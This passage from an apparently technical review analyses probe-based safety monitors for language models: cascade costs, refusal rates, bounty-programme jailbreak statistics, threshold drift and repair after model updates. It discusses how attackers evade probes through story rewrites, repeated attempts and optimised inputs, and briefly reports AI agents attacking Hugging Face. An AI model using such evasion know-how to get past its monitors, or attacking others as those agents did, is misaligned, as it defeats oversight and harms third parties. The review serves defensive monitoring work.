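For this comparison, the researchers chose each pair's weights to minimize the attack success rate on the test data, so every pair looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the pair that includes the probe, because equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

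### Costs and refusals in production

Anthropic ran the complete system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the larger classifier would therefore check 55,000, and the service would stop about 500. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this system with three earlier ones:

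| System | Computation (original design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output (original design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving comes from the probe. If screening took no computation and 5.5% of exchanges reached the larger classifier, the saving would be a factor of 1/0.055, or about 18. The rest comes from more efficient software and a newer classifier that needs less computation. Compared with the earlier cascade, which already had those improvements, the saving is a factor of 8. The formula for computation gives nearly the same result, 0.43/0.055, or about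 7.8.

In an experiment on the jailbreak data, a cascade with the probe cost a hundredth as much as the Haiku classifier alone and let fewer attacks succeed. In production, the saving relative to running that classifier on all traffic is smaller, closer to the factor of 18. A developer should therefore estimate costs from the share of real traffic that the probe passes on.

The final system also adds little compute in absolute terms. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the original design in the table adds the same proportion, the final system adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8% of the compute needed to run the model.

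Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. But their own version of that earlier design refused only 0.073%, and the two later systems without a probe refused less than the final one. The probe therefore let the system use much less computation but did not reduce refusals. The rates for the earlier systems come from the first week after each launch, when traffic may have been different, so the probe may not explain the gap between 0.036% and 0.050%.

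The 0.05% refusal rate is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful.

### Errors that a cascade cannot correct

The larger classifier can only correct errors in the exchanges it receives. In the example with one threshold, the probe did not send it 2% of harmful exchanges, so the detection rate could not exceed 98% even if the larger classifier made no errors.

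Distribution shift makes this worse because it often causes confident errors. A score near the threshold means the text resembles both harmful and harmless training examples, but the score does not measure how unfamiliar the text is. For example, a mean-pooling probe rates a short malware request inside a million tokens of code as clearly harmless, so the cascade never sends the prompt to the language model.

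The Gemini probe poses a similar risk because it misses 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Flash misses 21% of them, but it can help only with those whose scores fall between the two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues do not report the cascade's error rates on each dataset, so the improvement in the weighted error does not show how many of the probe's misses the cascade catches.

A developer should measure the probe's detection rate at the threshold for passing cases to the larger classifier, separately for long prompts, conversations and each kind of attack. For the cascade that used a small language model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set this threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. This protects against attacks similar to those already known. To look for others, the developer can also send the larger classifier a random sample of low-scoring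 exchanges. The sample has to be large. If one in 100,000 of these exchanges is a missed attack, checking 300,000 would find only about three.

### Probes in use in 2026

The three largest Western developers all now use probes. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's study led to probes against cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Anthropic uses probes to look for cyber misuse of Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to vetted partners, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card. In the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth also describes Anthropic's probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

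OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. According to the security company NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's system card, the system pauses a response when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to block the response or let it continue. The pause keeps harmful text from reaching the user during the slower check, and only users whose responses trigger an alarm have to wait.

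The same models have a second cascade, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a language model trained to reason about safety examines them. Filtering by topic is less likely to miss a cleverly worded attack than looking for signs of bad intent, as long as the topic remains recognisable. But it sends every ordinary biology question to the second model, which takes more compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that their own system differs by looking for jailbreak attempts in the first step.

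OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its models' own behaviour. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stronger monitoring throughout training after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SecurityWeek reports that activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anomalies to another automated stage. Monitoring a model's own behaviour is harder to test than monitoring for misuse, because developers have far more examples of harmful requests than of models acting against instructions.

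Newer systems may not have such low refusal rates. The blogger thezvi estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 intervene about 5% of the time, a hundred times the rate in the shadow deployment. The estimate is informal, and these safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and work on frontier AI models, while the earlier system covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The estimate also does not measure how well probes perform, because Anthropic uses "classifier" for both probes and separate language models.

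The high rate is partly deliberate. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it blocks some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. According to its description of the safeguards, the classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. Where they intervene, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. A false alarm therefore often gives the user a weaker answer rather than no answer, which makes a higher false positive rate easier to accept. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, also has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

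## Deliberate evasion

An attacker tries inputs, sees which ones get an answer, and keeps those. The inputs a probe receives therefore depend on the probe itself, unlike typing errors or pasted code repositories, which may fool it by accident. When a developer closes one gap, attackers look for another. A fixed test set does not change in response to the probe, so results on it are weak evidence of how the probe will perform against attackers who adapt.

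Repetition alone makes evasion much more likely. If each attempt independently has a 2.4% chance of going unnoticed, the probability that at least one goes unnoticed is 22% after ten attempts and 91% after a hundred. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so some requests may never succeed while others succeed on the first attempt.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker prepares it by querying a monitor of the same family and using the monitor's score or decision. An attack that only rewords a request until the language model stops refusing is non-adaptive by this definition.

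### Known jailbreaks and rewritten prompts

Kramár and colleagues included two sets of altered attacks in their test: known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories. The table gives the share each classifier missed.

| Classifier | Short attacks, unaltered | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention windows (selected probe) | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention windows in training, maximum in use | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
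| AlphaEvolve, final design | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 9.3% | 42.3% | 28.1% |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe missed jailbreaks less often than it missed unaltered attacks. These jailbreaks are meant to stop language models from refusing, and the unusual text they add may raise the probe's score. The same text may hurt a mean-pooling probe by acting as padding. A low miss rate on known jailbreaks therefore does not show that a probe would withstand an attack aimed at it.

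The stories were much harder for the selected probe. On the 431 stories in the test, the 95% intervals for the miss rate are 38% to 47% for the probe and 17% to 24% for Flash, so chance does not explain the difference. Not all probes share this weakness, since the version that uses the maximum missed only 23%. But that version also flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe (12.8% against 6.7%), which may account for part of its advantage.

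Every classifier was tested on the same stories, and none of the stories was made in response to the selected probe's decisions, although Kramár and colleagues call the set "adaptive red teaming". An attacker who could practise on that probe would probably do better than 42%.

An earlier, more adaptive method used a language model as the attacker and gave it ten turns for each request. After each turn, it was told whether it had passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. In a test of 100 requests with 20 runs each, this worked less well than ten independent first attempts, possibly only because the attacking model used the feedback poorly. A later search for better instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request had that 26% rate, ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. If some requests are harder than others, the average success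 rate over ten attempts would be lower.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which argues that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

### What counts as a successful attack

Rewriting a request can remove the harm from it. If a request for malware is rewritten as a request for a story in which a character merely mentions malware, the monitor should not flag it, and counting it as a missed attack would overstate the monitor's error rate. Kramár and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the monitor does not flag the prompt and a language model acting as judge rates the answer as harmful.

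The judge compares the answer to the rewritten request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original. The attack succeeds only if the first answer is at least as harmful as the second. If rewriting removes the request's harmful purpose, the answer is normally harmless and the attack fails.

The standard is strict, because an answer with most of the dangerous detail still fails if the comparison answer contains slightly more. An attack also fails if the guarded model refuses, even when the monitor has missed it. The success rates of 20% and 26% therefore measure the monitor and the model together and are not comparable with the probe's 42% miss rate.

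A definition of a successful attack also has to cover missing answers. In early runs by Kramár and colleagues, the automated search for better attacks found prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success. They changed the scoring to count a missing answer as a failure.

### Anthropic's bounty programme

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave human attackers access to a guarded Claude model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions. The highest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Unlike the Gemini test sets, this test let attackers see which attempts failed and change their approach.

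Language models graded the answers to each question against a list of key points based on the answer of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. An attack that produced harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

The campaigns differed in size, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare vulnerabilities per query. They leave out users whose refusal rate was 5% or less, because those users may have wanted access for other purposes. The table gives exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the counts.

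| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) |

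Four of the attacks on the first system and one on the second got the system to answer all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme found no such attack on the last two systems. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

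### What one finding in 198,000 queries can show

Anthropic describes the final system as substantially more robust than the original. Its observed rate is the lowest of the four, but it rests on a single finding. A Poisson calculation shows how easily that could happen by chance. At the first system's rate, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries is

λ = 198,000 × 13/695,000 = 3.70

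and the probability of finding one or none is

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.0246 × 4.70 = 0.116

So even if the final system were no better than the first, a campaign of this size would produce a result this good about 12% of the time. This figure treats the first system's rate as exactly known. Allowing for chance in both counts, by calculating how often at most one of the 14 findings would fall in the smaller campaign, raises the probability to 15%.

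The count is even weaker evidence that the final system differs from the second and third. If it had the same rate of findings as either of them, the probability of one finding or none would be about 48%. Anthropic would have needed about 540,000 queries with only one finding to distinguish the final system from those two at the usual 5% level.

Together, the three later systems had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If their underlying rate were the same as the first system's, a split at least this favourable would have a probability of about 4.5%. This is moderate evidence that the later designs are better. All three read the response together with the user's message, but only one uses a probe.

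These calculations probably understate the uncertainty because they treat queries as independent. A participant may send thousands of queries to refine one idea, and a good idea may produce several successful attacks. The number of skilled people in each campaign could matter more than the number of queries.

The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded model. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading lists, for practice. It raised the top reward but paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material would tend to increase the number of findings, while the lower rewards for narrower attacks could reduce it. The guarded model changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mainly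 on the classifiers.

The third and fourth campaigns had the most similar rules, so they offer the fairest comparison between the probe system and the earlier cascade. Their counts, 5 in 569,000 and 1 in 198,000, do not show which system is more robust. They are consistent with the probe system being about as robust as the cascade while using an eighth of the computation, but also with it being moderately less robust.

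Red-teaming a complete system can also reveal faults that testing the classifier alone cannot. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks.

### Higher costs for attackers

An imperfect monitor can still be useful if it makes attacks slower or less rewarding. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

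*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Targeted safeguards probably explain the gap, since the model's general ability was the same in both cases. Those safeguards may include separate classifiers and refusal training, so the figures don't show how much, if anything, a probe contributed.

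Evading a monitor can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the first system, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

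Failed attempts harm the attacker only if the service acts on them. Suppose it suspends an account after three flagged prompts, and attempts are independent. If the probe misses 42% of attempts, an attacker has about an 80% chance of getting at least one prompt past it before suspension, compared with about 7% if it misses 2.4%. An attacker can keep trying with more accounts, but has to obtain them.

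### How attackers learn a fixed classifier

Only one attacker has to do the work of finding an evasion method. The participant who broke Anthropic's final system reported spending 30 hours on it, but others could use the result in minutes until Anthropic changed the defence. Retraining a linear probe on the same data may not help, because training with the usual convex loss produces essentially the same weights. The developer then has to add examples of the new attack or change what the probe reads.

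The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating for cybersecurity jailbreaks that reflects how easy each one is to reuse, which a count of vulnerabilities does not. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3: how much capability it provides beyond existing tools, how many kinds of misuse it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The framework is a draft, and the group advises against relying on it yet.

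Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output, but published attacks have evaded probes. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), inputs optimised against a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B cut the probe's detection rate from 100% to 48% at a 5% false positive rate. A separate text classifier's rate fell only from 62.5% to 60%. The attacker had full access to the model and the probe, which users of a closed service do not have. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 40 attacks.

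The small effect on the text classifier supports using a second classifier with a different input. But in a cascade, the second classifier would receive only the 48% of attacks that this probe still flags at a 5% FPR. This limit is relevant to real systems because Anthropic's probe passes on a similar share of traffic, 5.5%. A text classifier that runs on all traffic would avoid the limit but use much more compute.

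*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key. An attacker may know the method and practise on a copy with a different key, but cannot prepare an attack directly against the deployed monitor. The study assumes that attackers cannot query the deployed monitor. A service that visibly stops a response breaks this assumption, because the attacker learns something about the monitor from each stopped response. A service that only records alarms and reviews accounts later reveals less, but the attacker already has the answer by then.

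Attackers who find one service too hard to attack may also switch to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks, tested on four frontier models, produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. The public benefit of one company's probe therefore depends partly on how capable the less protected models are.

For an individual service, a probe is most useful against people with little time or skill, whose failed attempts can get them suspended. An expert who can keep experimenting will probably find a way past it, and the damage then depends on how soon the developer notices and retrains the probe.

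## Setting the threshold and resetting it when traffic or the model changes

### The arithmetic of rare harm

When harmful prompts are rare, most of the prompts a probe flags can be harmless even if the probe seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has an FPR of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and an FNR of 8.6% on short attacks. At these rates it would flag about 91 harmful prompts and 7,000 harmless ones, so only 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. A probe with an FPR of 0.05% and the same FNR would flag about 500 harmless prompts, and about 15% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful.

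In general, let π be the share of prompts that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the FPR. The share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show that precision approaches zero as events become rarer, however good D and F are. Dividing the right flags by the wrong ones gives a simpler form:

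right flags / wrong flags = [π/(1 − π)] × (D/F)

In the example, D/F is 131, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 131. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so the precision is only 1.3%. Perfect detection would raise it to just 1.4%, while halving the FPR would nearly double it. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be about πD, or 0.009%.

Developers of network intrusion detectors have faced this base-rate problem for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning about it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand.

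### Blocking, escalating or logging

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after the probe flags a prompt. If the probe blocks prompts by itself, the service in the example wrongly refuses 77 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. At an FPR of 0.05%, it still refuses five or six harmless requests for each harmful one. The number of wrongly refused requests hardly depends on how common harmful requests are, so a developer can set a limit for it without knowing π.

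If the probe passes flagged prompts to a larger classifier, that classifier handles about 7,100 prompts instead of a million, and 1.3% of them are harmful instead of 0.01%. If the classifier flags 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, it flags 87 harmful prompts and 70 harmless ones, so more than half of the final flags are correct. This result depends on the 1% rate holding for the harmless prompts that the probe passes on, which resemble attacks more than ordinary prompts do.

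If the service only logs the flags, users never notice a false alarm, but someone has to read the log. At three minutes per flag, reviewing 7,100 flags would take 44 people eight hours. Reviewers could save time by looking only at accounts with at least three flags in a day. If errors are independent, a user who sends 20 ordinary prompts has a 0.04% chance of reaching three flags. But the Gemini probe flags 6.7% of harmless security questions. A user who asks 20 of those has a 15% chance, so the rule would single out people who work in security.

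False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly, for example at every step an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) takes. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that an FPR of 5% per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after ten independent checks and 64% after twenty. A developer should therefore choose the threshold from the highest score in each harmless task or conversation, not from the scores of individual checks.

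### Why a threshold can fail while AUROC holds

A shift that raises all scores by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the FPR. The table shows how much the FPR rises if harmless scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

| Intended FPR | FPR after all scores rise by 0.5σ | FPR after all scores rise by 1σ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
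| 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.1% |

When scores rise, false alarms grow by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A rise of 1σ multiplies them by 5 in the first row and by 22 in the last. If scores fall instead, false alarms drop but the probe misses more attacks, which is harder to notice because missed attacks don't prompt complaints.

The FPR can also change when the mix of prompts changes, even if each prompt's score stays the same. If 1% of a service's prompts are harmless security questions and the rest are ordinary, the Gemini probe's rates give an overall FPR of 0.76%. If news of a large data breach raises that share to 5%, the overall FPR rises to 1.0%.

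In practice, the share of inputs that exceeds a fixed threshold can rise or fall when the inputs change. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set the threshold of a probe for memorised text so that 10% of positions in a general text collection exceeded it. On other text, the share ranged from 3.8% for answers full of numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions. In work on Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems, neither of which used a probe, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%.

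In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for jailbreak detectors on four open models. They trained linear probes on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to real users' prompts from the ToxicChat collection. Finally, they reset the thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts. The detection rates are averages over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

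| Language model | FPR on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, reset for 5% FPR | Detection, reset for 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 77% | 40% | 19% |

With only 200 prompts, chance could raise an intended rate of 5% to about 9%, but not to 12% or more. The probes' harmless training examples also included Dolly prompts, so the probes had probably learned to give such prompts low scores, which made the threshold too low for other prompts. Developers should therefore not set a threshold on data from the same source as the training data. Thresholds set on one of two collections of real conversations carried over to the other more reliably, though not exactly.

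Resetting the threshold brought the FPR back to about 5% or less, but the probe then missed attacks that it had caught only at a threshold with excess false alarms. As with typing errors, no threshold can avoid this loss while keeping the FPR that low, because the probe scores too many real harmless prompts at least as high as those attacks.

The averages also hide complete failures. On Vicuna, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.885 for one type of attack that adds a meaningless suffix to the request, yet it detected none of these attacks at the 5% threshold. Sometimes a whole family of attacks scores just below the threshold. For a different detector, which compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the suffix attacks on Llama-2 from 11% to 100%. Before choosing a threshold, a developer should check how detection of each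 kind of attack changes around it. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published jailbreaks, so attackers who adapt could evade detection more often.

Statistical guarantees on the FPR do not protect against a distribution shift. Gao monitored an agent whose tools returned text with hidden malicious instructions. Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless cases using a method that keeps the FPR below 10% with 95% confidence, provided that later cases come from the same distribution. The test cases covered different tasks, and the probe's FPR on them was 18.7% (14 of 75). If the distribution had stayed the same, the chance of an FPR this high would have been 0.2%.

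### When the model changes

An update to the language model changes its activations, so it can affect the order of a probe's scores as well as their level. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and applied the old probes unchanged. After quantization, only 1% to 3% of the probes lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, depending on the method. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 43% lost that much, and 54% did when the fine-tuned model was also quantized. About one in seven probes ended below an AUROC of 0.70 after fine-tuning.

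Losses varied widely with the property a probe detects. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those that distinguish dangerous requests from similarly worded harmless ones. The median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in detection rate at an FPR of 1%. The percentages of probes are less precise than one would expect from 2,520 measurements, because the LoRA results come from only three fine-tuning runs on each model, and Duan measured each run at many layers and with several similar probes.

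Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reached a more favourable result with larger changes to the model. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, not yet trained to act as assistants. He then applied each probe to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with the help of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs requests such as "How can I kill a person?" with harmless ones such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

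For each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the mean activation on harmless prompts to the mean activation on harmful ones. This direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successor models, but the AUROC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest. On an independent set from OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A turn of this size sounds worse than it is. If harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with equal spread and their means lie d standard deviations apart, then

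AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two groups form round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, an old probe keeps a separation of d cos θ. For the reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, a new probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. The turn of 35.1 degrees would reduce d to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The old probe did slightly better than that, at 0.897. In all four families the old probes kept more of the separation on the reasoning models than the angle predicts, perhaps because part of the turn was perpendicular to the probe's weights. The uncertainty is large, however, and the angle did not predict which probes would lose accuracy.

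The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probes, which distinguish dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes, also used XSTest, and their median change in AUROC was only −0.005. His large losses came mainly from other properties and datasets. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan included early and late layers that a developer might not use. A developer therefore cannot assume that a probe will still work after fine-tuning, but can check by running the old probe on the new model with the labelled test set.

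The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold can rise even when AUROC barely changes. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at the default threshold of 0, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them on the base models. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC had changed by at most 0.042. Ordinary instructions caused few false alarms on the base models (0% to 3%). Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms on the OR-Bench prompts, but the probes would then miss many harmful ones, because their AUROCs on OR-Bench were only 0.67 to 0.84 to begin with.

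Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. Overfitting probably explains part of this drop, because the probes were trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights gives its own training examples extreme scores. The default threshold of 0 caught 59% to 81% of the same OR-Bench prompts, so the XSTest threshold must have been far above 0. Developers can avoid this particular error by setting thresholds on prompts the probe was not trained on.

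The right threshold can also vary by model in systems that don't use probes. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small language models that decide whether to offer a user a hint. The threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold across the models.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

If the AUROC has fallen after an update, the developer can often repair the probe. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the activations. He also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then reads Ax:

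z = w·(Ax) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe with new weights, so running the repaired probe takes no more computation than running the original. The repair does require activations from the old model, so the developer should save them for a fixed set of prompts before retiring that model.

This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in Duan's test. He counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a low bar for a deployed monitor. Typical recovery was much higher, at 92% to 102% of the loss for personal data probes and 99% to 111% for harmful request probes. These figures cover only AUROC, so a repaired probe still needs a new threshold.

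### Recalibrating on live traffic

The studies suggest a procedure for setting that threshold, although none tests the whole procedure. The developer first runs the probe on live traffic without acting on its output, as Anthropic did in its month-long shadow deployment. For a new model, the developer can run the probe on a copy of the traffic before release.

The developer then chooses the share of traffic to flag, such as 0.05%, and sets the threshold at the score that this share of prompts exceeds. This needs no labels. As long as the probe flags harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, the FPR cannot be higher than the share flagged. The sample has to be large. Among a million prompts, 500 exceed the threshold, and chance moves that number by about 9% either way. Among 10,000, only five do, so the threshold is much less reliable. The 3/n approximation for test sets also applies here.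 For 95% confidence that the FPR is below 5%, Gao requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and an FPR of 0.05% would take about 6,000. With the minimum number, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, so the monitor may miss many attacks. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, too few even for an FPR of 10%. The method therefore set no threshold, and the monitor's zero false alarms were not evidence of a low FPR.

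Labels are necessary to find out how many flags are right. A random sample would waste nearly all of them, since 2,000 prompts from the service in the first example would contain 0.2 harmful ones on average. The developer should instead label a larger share of the high scores and correct for this afterwards. If a band of scores contains N_k prompts, and n_k labelled ones include h_k harmful ones, the estimated number of harmful prompts is

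H = Σ N_k h_k / n_k

An invented day might look like this:

| Scores | Prompts | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 80 |
| Next 1% of traffic | 10,000 | 500 | 1 | 20 |
| All the rest | 989,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

About 8% of the flagged prompts are attacks. If the service blocks flagged prompts, the developer would probably raise the threshold. If a larger classifier checks them instead, lowering the threshold to include the second band would find perhaps 20 more attacks for 10,000 more checks. The estimate of 20 is rough because it is based on only one attack found.

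The estimated number of harmful prompts also helps determine how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. In the Gemini study's weighted error, 0.1 percentage points of FPR on ordinary prompts count as much as 1 point of FNR. If 100 in a million prompts are harmful, one missed attack therefore counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. If 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would make one missed attack count as much as 100 false alarms.

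After launch, tracking the daily share of flagged prompts is an easy way to notice that scores may have shifted. Under the normal distribution used above, a rise of 0.1σ in all scores would increase daily flags from 500 to about 710, well beyond chance variation. But the service should not reset the threshold automatically to keep the share constant. If a new jailbreak spreads and harmful prompts rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, a threshold that always flags 500 prompts would miss at least half of them. Before changing the threshold, the developer should label some of the new flags to check whether they are false alarms.

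The whole procedure has to be repeated after every update to the model. Duan recommends checking probes after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantization. The spot checks should include the share of inputs flagged, because scores can shift even when AUROC barely changes.

### Missed attacks

Live traffic is far better for measuring how many alarms are false than how many attacks the probe misses. In the table of labelled prompts, the probe appears to detect 80 of 100 attacks, or 80%. But if the developer labels 1,000 low-scoring prompts and finds none harmful, up to 0.3% of low-scoring prompts could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the probe would have missed almost 3,000 attacks among the remaining 989,000 prompts, and its detection rate would be below 3%. To show that it missed at most 20, the developer would have to label about 148,000 low-scoring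 prompts without finding an attack.

A language model could label that many, but its errors would dominate the results. If it wrongly called one harmless prompt in 1,000 harmful, it would flag about 148 prompts in a sample that contained no attacks, and people would have to check each one. Both people and models can also overlook the well-disguised attacks that the probe is most likely to miss.

The developer can mix known attacks into the silent run and count how many score above the new threshold. This shows whether an update has weakened detection of those attacks, but not how well the probe detects attacks that nobody has collected. Because the probe blocks nothing during a silent run, the run also cannot show how attackers will adapt once blocking starts.
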